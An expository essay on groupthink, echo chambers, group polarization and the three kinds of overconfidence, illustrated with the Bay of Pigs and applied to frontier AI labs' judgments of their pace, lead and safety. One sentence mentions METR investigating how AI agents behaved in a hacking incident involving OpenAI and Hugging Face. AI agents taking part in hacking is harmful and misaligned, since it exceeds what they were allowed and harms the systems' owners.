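# Groupthink and organizational echo chambers as sources of overconfidence in AI programs

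## What groupthink, echo chambers and overconfidence are

Groupthink, echo chambers and overconfidence are ideas from psychology and philosophy that help explain how members of an organization can rate its prospects higher than the evidence allows. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the word groupthink in the early 1970s to explain American foreign-policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. These ideas now come up in arguments about frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models, and state AI programs, which are government efforts to build, fund or direct advanced AI for national advantage. Both keep much of their work secret, and both must decide how fast to go and what precautions to take based largely on their own estimate of how well they are doing.

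### A campaign that expected to win

Mitt Romney's advisers went into the night of the November 2012 US presidential election believing he would beat Barack Obama. "I don't think there was one person who saw this coming," a senior adviser said in CBS News' *Adviser*, an account of the defeat. The advisers had not worried much about the public polls because they thought the pollsters had sampled too many Democrats, and in their own polls they assumed a turnout more favorable to Romney. According to The New Republic's *The Internal Polls That Made Mitt Romney Think He'd Win*, the campaign's last polls put Romney 3.5 points ahead in New Hampshire, where he lost by 5.6, and 2.5 points ahead in Colorado, where he lost by 5.4.

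Yet a senior Romney strategist had seen the loss coming. An article on the politics site Good Authority, whose writer also co-wrote *The Gamble*, a book on that election, reported that the strategist had run simulations using the campaign's own polls. The simulations never made Romney the favorite, and by the end they gave him an 18% chance. Other staff judged by the rallies. "That is not what a losing campaign looks like," said one who had been to a rally in Philadelphia. So the campaign had a sound forecast, but many of its members seem to have believed something else. It is harder to tell how firmly they believed it, since a losing campaign has every reason to sound cheerful in public. AI companies also have reason to sound optimistic to investors, so it is similarly hard to tell how firmly they believe what they say to them.

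### Groupthink, bubbles and echo chambers

In *Groupthink*, Janis used the word for a close-knit group's drive for agreement when it is strong enough to override realistic appraisal of the alternatives. Members judge their colleagues' ideas leniently even in their private thoughts, so groupthink doesn't require anyone to suppress doubts deliberately. Psychologists call a group's closeness cohesion, meaning how strongly members feel attached to the group and want to stay in it. Janis did not think every cohesive group falls into groupthink, and psychologists still disagree about how much harm cohesion does.

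Groupthink concerns how a group's members deal with each other. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen looks at how a group deals with outsiders, and distinguishes two things that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear other views. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people get their news from friends, and friends tend to agree. In an echo chamber, members do hear other views but have already learned to distrust anyone who holds them. They trust insiders more and dismiss outsiders as ignorant or dishonest. To belong, a person has to share certain core beliefs, including that outsiders should not be trusted.

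Contrary evidence can change minds in a bubble, because the members have no existing reason to dismiss it, but in an echo chamber it may even strengthen the belief. Romney's campaign had some of both, since its rallies were full of supporters and its advisers had already dismissed the public pollsters as biased.

Nguyen argues that agreement is weak evidence among people chosen because they agree. Suppose a man who thinks the Paleo diet is the best one gathers a circle of people he trusts because they think so too. Their agreement should hardly make him more confident, even if each of them reached the view independently, since his way of choosing them guaranteed it. A lab that recruits people who expect powerful AI soon is in a similar position when it finds that its whole staff expects it. Nguyen thinks agreement can still be evidence when people rely on others' analysis. Most scientists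 accept climate change without having analyzed the data themselves, but their numbers count for something because they have good reasons for choosing the specialists they rely on.

Discounting outsiders can be reasonable, because they often know less. One remedy is outside review, in which people whom an organization neither employs nor directs examine its claims, but the public may learn little from it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models saw confidential data on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anyone who relies on the published version to dispute the pace of AI with Anthropic's staff has less evidence than the staff do. Calling a lab an echo chamber therefore requires showing that its members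 discount outsiders more than this gap in knowledge warrants.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy found that researchers had been using the word "overconfidence" for three different errors, which the paper named overestimation, overplacement and overprecision.

Overestimation is rating one's own performance or chances higher than they turn out to be. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company's next family of models, Llama 4, was making great progress and that the larger model was "looking good too" (Fortune, 2025). By May, engineers were reportedly struggling to make the flagship model, Behemoth, much better, and its release had slipped to June and then to "fall or later" (Nusca, 2025).

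Overplacement is wrongly rating oneself above others. Zuckerberg told the same investors that the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead" and that Llama and other open models could well become the most advanced that year. According to *花数百亿美元赌AI，扎克伯格终于等到Meta的翻身仗？* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese account of Meta's later comeback, Llama 4 fell short of outside expectations and Meta trailed for nearly a year. Zuckerberg has since said that he was unhappy with the path Llama 4 was on. Nobody outside the company can know what he privately expected in January 2025, and a chief executive talking to investors has reason to sound confident whatever he believes.

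Overprecision is being surer of a judgment than its accuracy warrants. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below two, thought this was more likely too high than too low, and still called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was therefore more precise than the company's knowledge supported, and the company seems to have known this. If the statement was wrong, it underrated AI's effect, so overprecision should not be equated with optimism.

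Moore and Healy's experiment is evidence against treating the three errors as one trait that some people have and others lack. They had 82 students take 18 ten-question quizzes each and estimate both their own score and that of another participant picked at random. After hard quizzes, the students believed they had got 1.50 answers right on average, when they had got 0.71. After easy ones, they believed they had got 8.64 right, slightly below the actual 8.86. Yet they tended to overplace themselves on the easy quizzes and underplace themselves on the hard ones.

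Moore and Healy explain the pattern by what people can see. Suppose a student expects everybody to score about 5 out of 10, and then scores 9. Part of the surplus may be due to an easy quiz, which would have lifted everyone, and part to her own skill or luck. Her best guess at the others' average is

a × 5 + (1 − a) × 9, where a = v_L / (v_S + v_L).

Here v_L is how much she thinks individual skill and luck vary, and v_S is how much she thinks quizzes vary in difficulty. If she thinks the two are equal, a is one half, and she guesses that the others averaged 7 and that she is two points ahead. But if the quiz was easy, the others also scored 9, and each of them also believes they are two points ahead.

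Researchers at a secretive lab can be in the same position as the student. If they get a better result than they expected and cannot see what their rivals have, they can reasonably conclude that they are ahead. Several labs can do this at once without vanity or groupthink. By the same reasoning, a lab whose work goes worse than it expected should tend to think it is behind.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In an invented example, a lab writes down sixty forecasts about its own milestones and checks them a year later.

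| Stated chance | Number of forecasts | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 11 | 55% |

This lab is well calibrated when it gives something an even chance, but when it is 90% sure, it is right only 11 times out of 20 instead of 18. Real people do no better on some tasks. Moore and Healy report that when researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains, say, the length of the Nile, the range contains the right answer less than half the time. Soll, Palley and colleagues found in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people know their knowledge has gaps but do not know how to allow for them when they assign probabilities.

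Nobody can check calibration on a single event. Romney's defeat is consistent with the strategist's 18%, but it would also have been consistent with 40%. The race to build some decisive AI system first will also have only one outcome, so evidence about AI insiders' calibration has to come from things they forecast often, such as release dates and test scores.

### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

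People inside AI programs may believe that AI will advance fast, that their own program will come first, and that they can run it safely. People often hold these beliefs together, but the evidence for each is different. A researcher who has watched a model finish a week's work in an afternoon has learned something about the pace of AI, but very little about what rivals have developed or whether her company's safeguards will hold.

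Meta was right in 2025 that AI would advance quickly, but it misjudged its own position. By November 2026, Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to an independent analysis covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Meta had meanwhile fallen behind, and Zuckerberg could not say until October 2026 that its new Muse models had reached the frontier, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*.

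METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable to Anthropic's August report on safety than on pace. The reviewers agreed with the company that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Being a leading AI company also doesn't prove that a company has its AI under control. OpenAI is among the leaders, and METR has had to investigate how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

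### What inflated confidence costs

Moore and Healy note that researchers have blamed overconfidence for wars, strikes and lawsuits. In all three, the two sides could settle but may fight instead because each expects to win.

Two rivals with equal chances of winning a prize can split it evenly or race for all of it. Suppose each values a share x of the prize at √x, a standard way to model someone for whom the first half matters more than the second. A certain half is worth √0.5, or about 0.707. The whole prize is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so a race with probability p of winning is worth p. Racing is better than splitting only if the chance of winning exceeds about 71%.

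The true chance is 50%, so both sides should take the half. But if each believes its chance is 75%, it compares 0.75 with 0.707, the value of a certain half, and races. The two chances can't add up to 150%, but neither side can tell that they do from its own estimate alone. Each gives up a certain half of the prize for an even chance of the whole, which is worth 0.5 to it, the same as a certain quarter.

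The 71% threshold depends on using the square root to value the prize. A rival who values the whole prize twice as much as half of it will race if it thinks its chance of winning is above 50%, so the slightest overplacement is enough. The threshold rises if racing is dangerous. With a one-in-ten chance of an accident that destroys the prize for everyone, a race is worth only 0.9 × p, and the chance of winning has to exceed 79%. Rivals who put their chance of winning at 75% would then hold back, unless they also believed they could avoid the accident. Overconfidence about safety can therefore start a race that overconfidence about winning would not have started alone.

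Real rivals are seldom offered a guaranteed half. Zuckerberg has rejected a coordinated slowdown of AI development, and Forlini explains that if one company refuses, the others have to speed up or risk falling behind. A lab that expects its rivals to refuse has a reason to race even if it rates its own chances as low, so racing does not show that it is overconfident.

### Where insiders' confidence might come from

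A group may be confident because members keep their doubts to themselves for the sake of the group. Like-minded people may also speak freely but treat one another's agreement as evidence, and move further in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. Organizational routine can create confidence too, when departures from safe practice come to look normal because nothing has yet gone wrong and the division of labor keeps warnings from the people who decide. Or insiders may know more because they have seen results that outsiders have not, and some of their confidence may be justified.

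## The view that close-knit groups silence their own doubts

Janis built his theory around the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy let the Central Intelligence Agency land about 1,400 Cuban exiles on Cuba's south coast to bring down Fidel Castro, and Castro's forces beat them in three days. Janis wondered why such intelligent men had fallen for what he called a "stupid, patchwork plan", according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*. During a seminar at Yale, he thought that the men might have behaved like the ordinary small groups he studied, whose members look for agreement when solidarity is high. He read the records of several other policy failures, published the theory in *Victims of Groupthink* in 1972 and revised it in 1982. The writer William H. Whyte had used the word "groupthink" in Fortune magazine in 1952, but Janis gave it its psychological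 meaning.

### From cohesion to a bad decision

Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, describes Janis's 1982 version of the theory as a chain that starts with a cohesive group. Groupthink is more likely when the group has little contact with outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred option, it has no habit of making decisions methodically, or its members resemble each other. Stress also raises the risk, especially when members face an outside threat and see little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or when a recent failure has shaken them. Janis thought that none of these conditions would produce groupthink in a group without cohesion.

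People who share responsibility for a grave decision feel anxious about it, and in Janis's view they reassure one another to protect their self-esteem and stay calm. Open disagreement removes that reassurance, because each member then has to face the possibility of a serious mistake and find out how large the risk is. So members avoid the points they disagree on, often without quite realizing it. If Janis is right, some of a group's confidence comes from its members' efforts to stay calm.

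Janis distinguished groupthink from fear of punishment. He expected members of a closer group to worry less about the consequences of speaking up, because they feel accepted, but to feel a stronger inner pull to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. Someone affected by groupthink therefore starts to lose their doubts rather than knowingly hiding them, as a frightened subordinate would.

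Janis listed eight symptoms in three classes.

| Class | Symptom | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating the group | Illusion of invulnerability | Dangers look small and large risks look acceptable |
| Overestimating the group | Belief in the group's own morality | Members stop asking ethical questions |
| Closed-mindedness | Collective rationalization | Members explain warnings away |
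| Closed-mindedness | Stereotypes of rivals | Opponents look too weak or stupid to win |
| Pressure toward uniformity | Self-censorship | Doubters keep quiet and play down their own doubts |
| Pressure toward uniformity | Illusion of unanimity | Silence looks like agreement |
| Pressure toward uniformity | Direct pressure on dissenters | Doubters soften or drop their objections |
| Pressure toward uniformity | Mindguards | Some members keep unwelcome information from the rest |

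Three of these raise confidence directly and match the three kinds of overconfidence fairly well. A group that feels invulnerable overestimates its chances. One that thinks its rivals are weak or stupid ranks itself too high against them, which is overplacement. A group that believes everyone agrees is likely to be surer of its judgment than the evidence allows, which is overprecision. Rationalization, self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and mindguards act indirectly, by keeping out information that would have lowered confidence.

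The symptoms also reinforce each other. Suppose six of ten advisers privately doubt a plan and none of them says so. Each doubter sees nine colleagues who seem to support it, when only four do, and so has more reason to think his doubt is mistaken. If he then speaks in favor of the plan to fit in, he gives the other five doubters more reason to distrust their doubts.

Janis also listed seven flaws in how a group suffering from groupthink makes decisions. Its members consider few alternatives and don't think hard about their aims. They neglect the risks of the plan they favor, never reconsider options they have rejected, seek little expert information, attend mainly to facts that suit them, and make no plan for what to do if things go wrong. Janis thought such a group was unlikely to succeed, though it could still get lucky.

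### The plan to overthrow Castro

The CIA started in January 1960 with a plan to send fewer than thirty exiles to join the anti-Castro underground. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard teaching case (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), describes how the plan grew. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, decided that Cuba had no real organized underground to supply, and by November the CIA was training an invasion force. Kennedy inherited the project when he took office in January 1961. The CIA first wanted to land at Trinidad, a city near mountains where guerrillas were fighting Castro. Kennedy thought this too conspicuous and on March 11 asked for something quieter. Within four days the planners had moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs.

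Kennedy's advisers believed they could hide the American role in the Bay of Pigs invasion, although The New York Times had reported in January that the exiles were training in Guatemala. They also believed that obsolete B-26 bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against his army, and that he wasn't smart enough to put down an uprising. Janis points out that none of them questioned the CIA's planners about these assumptions.

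The CIA expected a large uprising. In a paper of March 16, now in the National Archives (1961), it estimated that a quarter of Cubans would actively support a force that got ashore and that at most a fifth would oppose it. The CIA's inspector general later concluded that the agency had "no intelligence evidence" that significant numbers of Cubans would join the invaders, according to documents posted by the National Security Archive (2026).

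Kennedy thought that if all else failed, the exiles could "melt into the mountains" and fight on as guerrillas. That made sense at Trinidad, but the Bay of Pigs lay among swamps, eighty miles from the mountains. Bates and Rosenbloom write that nobody pointed this out to him. In April, Bissell was still telling Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, that failure was almost impossible because the men could become guerrillas.

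The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had sent officers to inspect the exiles' camps. The officers put the odds at 85 to 15 against surprising Castro and warned that the operation would fail without surprise. Together, those judgments gave the invasion at most a 15% chance of success. According to Walter Poole's official history of the Joint Chiefs, which the Pentagon published in 2011, the Chiefs told Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara that the officers' evaluations were generally valid and repeated their view that the initial assault should succeed.

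### Who doubted, and who heard them

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, wrote to Kennedy in February urging him to drop the plan. On April 5 he wrote again, arguing that the world would hold the United States responsible and that Castro was probably too strong for a single landing to topple. But in the meetings he asked only "a few timid questions". He was new to government and thought that pressing his objections would only earn him a reputation as a nuisance.

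J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, did speak against the invasion, at an April 4 meeting to which Kennedy had invited him. Kennedy then polled his advisers on the plan without opening Fulbright's objections to discussion. None of them voted no, though several later claimed to have had serious doubts. Kennedy did not call on Schlesinger but asked for his opinion privately afterward.

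Other people kept doubts from reaching the group, a role Janis calls "mindguard." On April 11, Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside, told him that the president had made up his mind, and said, "Don't push it any further." Janis treats this as a clear case. He gives Secretary of State Dean Rusk as another, because Rusk did not pass on the strong objections of three officials outside the group, including his deputy, Chester Bowles, and his intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman.

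General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also held back. He later recalled arguing before the April 4 meeting that the Bay of Pigs was a worse site than Trinidad. An assistant secretary of state told him that the president had already decided, so Lemnitzer did not raise the objection with Kennedy.

All this fits Janis's description of the symptoms better than his explanation of them. Schlesinger still disagreed and put his objections in writing twice, but he otherwise kept quiet because of his low standing. Lemnitzer deferred to a decision he thought Kennedy had already made. Solidarity is an unlikely reason for the Chiefs' silence, since the official history describes them as having little in common with the president. Kennedy said afterward that one always assumes "the military and intelligence people have some secret" that others lack. People can defer to supposed expertise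 in this way even in a group with no cohesion. Robert Kennedy's appeal to Schlesinger to help the president is closer to Janis's explanation. Rose reports that Kramer, who reviewed declassified records of the decision in 1998, found signs of political motives and not necessarily of groupthink.

Some of the evidence also depends on what people remembered after a public failure, when it was convenient to have had doubts. The records of the April 4 meeting are hard to reconcile. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff history, Rusk spoke against the plan there, while Bates and Rosenbloom describe him as offering only gentle warnings in the planning meetings. Fulbright's and Schlesinger's memos are better evidence because they predate the invasion. They also show that Kennedy had received warnings, so silence in the meetings misled him less than it misled his advisers about one another's views.

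### What "a fair chance" meant

The Joint Chiefs had reviewed the earlier Trinidad plan at Kennedy's request, and on February 3 they wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) shows how differently people read those words. General David Gray, who wrote the report, meant them as a warning, the way a C on a test means a fair performance, and he later said the Chiefs had thought the odds were about three in ten. But General David Shoup, who headed the Marine Corps and was one of the Chiefs, took the assessment to mean that the plan "should have accomplished the mission". The plan's supporters kept quoting the phrase in briefing papers, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the invasion.

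Friedman's figure comes from an interview that Gray gave about fifteen years later, when he was still troubled that he had not insisted on numbers. He may have remembered being more pessimistic than he was in 1961, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff history supports his account. It records that Gray's group concluded the exiles could hold out for four days if they had complete surprise and control of the air. General Earle Wheeler, the director of the Chiefs' staff, wanted an overall verdict and suggested the word "fair". Gray agreed, and when Wheeler asked for something more, Gray calculated the odds as "thirty in favor and seventy against". Wheeler then told Lemnitzer that the plan was "basically sound" and left the odds out.

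The Chiefs' report, printed by the State Department as *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, gives no odds but contains many reservations. The Chiefs called the arrangements for supplying the force "marginal at best" and admitted that they knew about the exiles' fighting quality only from second- and third-hand reports. They wrote that without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually wipe out the beachhead. Soon after the invasion, McNamara said he had known the Chiefs thought it was unlikely to work, but according to the official history, he very likely didn't realize what "fair" meant.

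In their next report, in March, the Chiefs rated the Bay of Pigs the best of three new options but thought none as good as Trinidad. McNamara misread the report and believed they now preferred the Bay of Pigs. On March 16 Kennedy asked Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, for the chance of success, and Burke said about 50%. By April Bissell was telling Robert Kennedy it was two in three. The Kennedys therefore heard higher odds than Gray's for a plan the Chiefs considered worse. This shows that a group can end up with an inflated estimate even if nobody suppresses a doubt, because a vague word replaced Gray's number as the estimate went up the chain of command. The figures came from different men, so they do not show that anyone grew more confident.

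### The landing

On April 15 exile pilots bombed three Cuban airfields but destroyed only five aircraft for certain. The cover story that the pilots were defectors from Castro's air force was discredited within a day, and Kennedy, on Rusk's advice, cancelled the strikes planned for the morning of the landing. When the exiles came ashore early on April 17, some of their boats sank on coral reefs that the CIA had mistaken for seaweed and cloud reflections in aerial photographs. Castro's planes sank the ship carrying the brigade's reserve ammunition and drove another aground.

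Castro sent about 20,000 troops with tanks and artillery. No uprising came. Nobody had told the Cuban underground the date of the invasion, and the police rounded up 200,000 people in Havana alone. On April 19 Lemnitzer suggested to Kennedy that the brigade turn to guerrilla warfare, and was surprised when Bissell said the men were not prepared to do so. According to Bates and Rosenbloom, 114 exiles died and Castro's forces captured 1,189.

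Burke thought the plan was not bad and blamed the failure on changes to it, above all the cancelled air strikes. If he was right, the disaster is weaker evidence about how well the group had judged its chances. But the Chiefs had written in February that, even at the better site, the exiles would need an uprising or reinforcements to win in the end. More air strikes might have helped them hold on longer but would not have supplied either one.

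### The missile crisis

In October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. He chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and the Soviets withdrew the missiles. Janis used the episode as his main contrast to the Bay of Pigs, because he thought essentially the same people had made a much better decision by changing how they worked.

Kennedy had begun to change things soon after the invasion. In May 1961 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote to him that the White House had "a problem of management". Bundy complained that Kennedy would not sit still and that calling three meetings in five days was foolish, according to American Heritage. In June Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs that he expected their advice "direct and unfiltered".

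Kennedy went further during the missile crisis. In 1961 he had let the CIA's men dominate the meetings and answer each doubt as soon as someone raised it. This time, according to Janis, he invited outside experts and let the group's members question them carefully. He encouraged members to discuss the options with people they trusted in their own departments, split them into subgroups, and stayed away from meetings so that they would not just follow him. These steps addressed insulation, a directive leader and a lack of methodical procedures, three of the faults in Janis's model.

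Janis's comparison is weakened by the fact that more than the procedure had changed. Rusk, McNamara and Bundy took part both times, but Kennedy had eased out Bissell and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, who had presented the Cuban plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff history also records an almost complete turnover among the Chiefs. Those who remained had just been through a humiliating failure. Janis counted recent failure among the conditions that encourage groupthink, so his model would imply that the new procedure caused the improvement, but the failure may have made everyone more careful.

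Even with the better procedure, Kennedy's advisers lacked important information. American analysts spotted short-range missiles in Cuba that could carry nuclear warheads, but US policymakers learned only in 1992 that the warheads had been there during the crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. An American invasion could have faced those weapons. The advisers' discussion was more open than in 1961, but the good outcome may have been partly luck.

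Janis drew nine recommendations from this case and the Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild Europe after the Second World War. He advised, for example, that a leader not state a preference at the start and that a group hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts before committing. He also wanted someone at every meeting to play devil's advocate, though later researchers have questioned how well assigned dissent works. Janis presented his remedies as hypothetical.

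### Other cases, and a strict condition

Janis found the same pattern in the US Navy's failure to prepare for the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and in the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. At Pearl Harbor, when Admiral Husband Kimmel's intelligence chief told him that the Navy had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, Kimmel joked about it. In 1964 some of President Lyndon Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if it didn't, the answer was that another four weeks would. Johnson greeted one doubter on his staff, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Moyers was free to disagree as long as he kept his doubts from outsiders and didn't challenge the group's basic assumptions.

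The history of almost any failure includes one or two such incidents, and Janis did not think that was enough to diagnose groupthink. He wrote in 1989 that an investigator must see whether "practically all the symptoms" were present, along with the conditions that lead to groupthink and the flawed decision-making that results from it. He was also thinking of decisions made under severe stress, not everyday management. An engineer at an AI lab who keeps a safety worry to herself shows at most one of the eight symptoms, and if she is afraid of losing her job, her silence may not be groupthink at all. To apply the label properly, an investigator would need to know what people at the lab said and held back before a particular decision. Such information about the Bay of Pigs took a long time to emerge, and the CIA inspector general's report stayed secret until the late 1990s.

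## The view that agreement raises confidence even when nobody is silenced

A group can become overconfident even when everyone speaks freely, whereas in Janis's model it does so because its members lose or hide their doubts. If members already lean the same way or know the same facts, their agreement is weaker evidence than they think. An AI lab that put no pressure on dissenters could still overrate its prospects in this way.

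### Discussion among people who lean the same way

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni introduced the idea of group polarization, in which a whole group's views shift rather than split into two camps, in 1969. They had 140 male secondary-school students discuss Americans and the French president, Charles de Gaulle, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. The students were French and, as Brauer et al. (1995) note, already thought well of de Gaulle and badly of Americans. Discussion strengthened both attitudes.

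Two groups that lean opposite ways therefore move apart. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. When two groups move apart on a factual question, such as how fast the planet is warming, they cannot both be getting closer to the truth.

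Factors other than its initial leaning can also move a group. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens and found that juries awarded systematically more money than their median juror had favored beforehand. They attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that gave arguments for higher awards an advantage in discussion. A team at an AI lab might have a similar asymmetry if members find it easier to argue for an ambitious schedule than for a cautious one, though that is a guess.

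Polarization can be reasonable. Suppose there are seven equally good arguments for option A and four for option B. Three colleagues all know the four arguments for B and the same four for A, and each knows one more argument for A that the others haven't heard. Each starts out favoring A by five arguments to four. If they share everything they know, each ends up favoring A by seven to four and has good reason to be more confident. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, use this case to explain the psychologists Burnstein and Vinokur's theory that groups polarize because members hear new arguments for the side they already favor.

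### Talking about what everyone already knows

Stasser and Titus were more interested in what happens when the same eleven arguments are distributed less favorably. Each colleague again knows all four arguments for B, but only three for A, two of which nobody else knows. All three colleagues prefer B, although together they know seven arguments for A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. They could correct the mistake by telling each other everything they know.

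Stasser and Titus doubted that real groups would do this. People tend to bring up points that support the option they already prefer. A fact everyone knows also has more chances to come up. If each of four members has an even chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 94% of the time, compared with 50% for a fact known to only one.

To test this, they asked 228 psychology students to read about three imaginary candidates for student body president and then choose one in groups of four. Candidate A had eight attractive traits and four unattractive ones. Candidates B and C had four of each, and the rest of each profile was neutral. In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In others, each student read only two of A's attractive traits but all four unattractive ones, and read a partial profile of B or C that made that candidate look much better than the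 full one did. Every fact still went to at least one member of the group, and the experimenters warned the students that their colleagues might know things they did not.

| What members read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A afterward | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profiles | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Divided facts, favoring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Divided facts, half the group leaning to B and half to C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

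Overall, 18% of the groups with divided information chose the best candidate. The students gave their final preferences on private questionnaires, so they were probably not just going along with the group in public. In the groups whose facts favored B, support for him rose from 61% to 75%. Students with divided information also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before it, but not more of his bad points. Most of them had known the good points all along.

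Disagreement between students who preferred B and those who preferred C did not help groups choose A, although Stasser and Titus had expected it to make them discuss the candidates more thoroughly. Only seven groups with divided information chose A, and each happened to include at least two members who had preferred A from the start. This suggests that a lab gains little from arguing over two plans if nobody favors the better third one.

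The students were choosing among imaginary candidates with nothing at stake, but later research found similar results. In 2012 Lu and colleagues combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. According to *Quality of group decisions by board members*, they found that groups often fail to share what individual members know and tend to stick with the option most members preferred at the start. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of discussion about facts that a single member knew affected the quality of their decisions.

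At an AI lab, everyone may have seen the latest test scores while only one engineer knows that a safeguard failed last week. She may be willing to mention the failure but not do so, because the meeting is about the scores and nobody asks.

### Confidence without accuracy

Stasser and Titus measured which candidate the students preferred but not how sure they were. Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, measured the confidence of people who talked a decision over with others and then made the final choice alone. When these people predicted the results of sports matches, talking made them more confident but no more accurate, and their confidence did not become a better guide to when they were right. In Moore and Healy's terms, talking had made them more overprecise.

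Heath and Gonzalez also checked whether people were learning from each other. Even people whose partners all disagreed with them frequently neither changed their choice nor became less sure of it, as they should have if they had heard good arguments against it. In a third study, participants who built a case for their position alone also became more confident. Heath and Gonzalez concluded that conversation raises confidence mainly because people have to explain their choices, a process they call "rationale construction." If this is right, a team that keeps presenting its plan to colleagues, managers and investors may grow surer of it without learning anything new.

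People can share misplaced confidence without talking to each other. Koriat (2012) reviewed experiments in which people chose between two answers without knowing what others had chosen. They were more confident in answers that many others also picked, right or wrong. On questions that most people got wrong, the more confident people did worse. Koriat proposes that people sample clues from what they know and feel sure when most of the clues point the same way. People who draw on the same clues will tend to reach the same answer with similar confidence, so several confident colleagues may be no better evidence than one.

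Minson et al. (2011) found that pairs estimated quantities more accurately when they agreed on a joint estimate than when they worked individually, especially if they discussed it instead of just exchanging numbers. Long-term dance partners estimating their own performance scores were an exception. Both partners tended to guess too high, and working together did not make them more accurate.

Averaging cancels errors only when they run in opposite directions. If a couple's true score is 70 and the partners guess 60 and 84, their average is 72, which is closer than either guess. If they guess 80 and 84, their average is 82, which is still far too high. Colleagues who estimate how far their own lab is ahead are much like the dancers, because they are judging their own work and have probably seen the same encouraging results.

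Minson et al. found that pairs became more accurate when members asked each other about the reasons for their estimates than when they explained their own. Asking questions is a way to find out what someone else knows. The result also fits Heath and Gonzalez's finding that explaining makes people more confident.

Working together can also make people less willing to listen to outsiders. *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which people made estimates alone or in pairs and could then revise them after seeing outside estimates. The pairs were too confident to make much use of the outside estimates, and their revised estimates were no more accurate than those of people who had worked alone. They would have done significantly better by giving the outside estimates more weight. Unlike the members of Nguyen's echo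 chambers, these pairs had not learned to distrust outsiders.

### Planning for success

People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. *Collaborative planning and prediction* (Buehler, Messervey and Griffin, 2005) tested whether groups predict more accurately than individuals. Two of the studies followed hundreds of business students through long group projects (reported in Jarrett, 2005, *Is your time always running out?*). The students first predicted individually how long each stage would take and then agreed on a group prediction. Both predictions were too optimistic, and the group's was more so. In a third study, participants predicted how long a group puzzle would take them, and discussion made them more optimistic even though the experimenters had told them how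 long other groups had needed.

Buehler and colleagues traced the extra optimism to what people talked about. Groups concentrated on reasons they would succeed, such as their own skill or their teammates', and said less about what might delay them. Jarrett adds that members may have wanted their teammates to see them as positive. That would be mild social pressure, so these studies are imperfect evidence that groups become overconfident without it.

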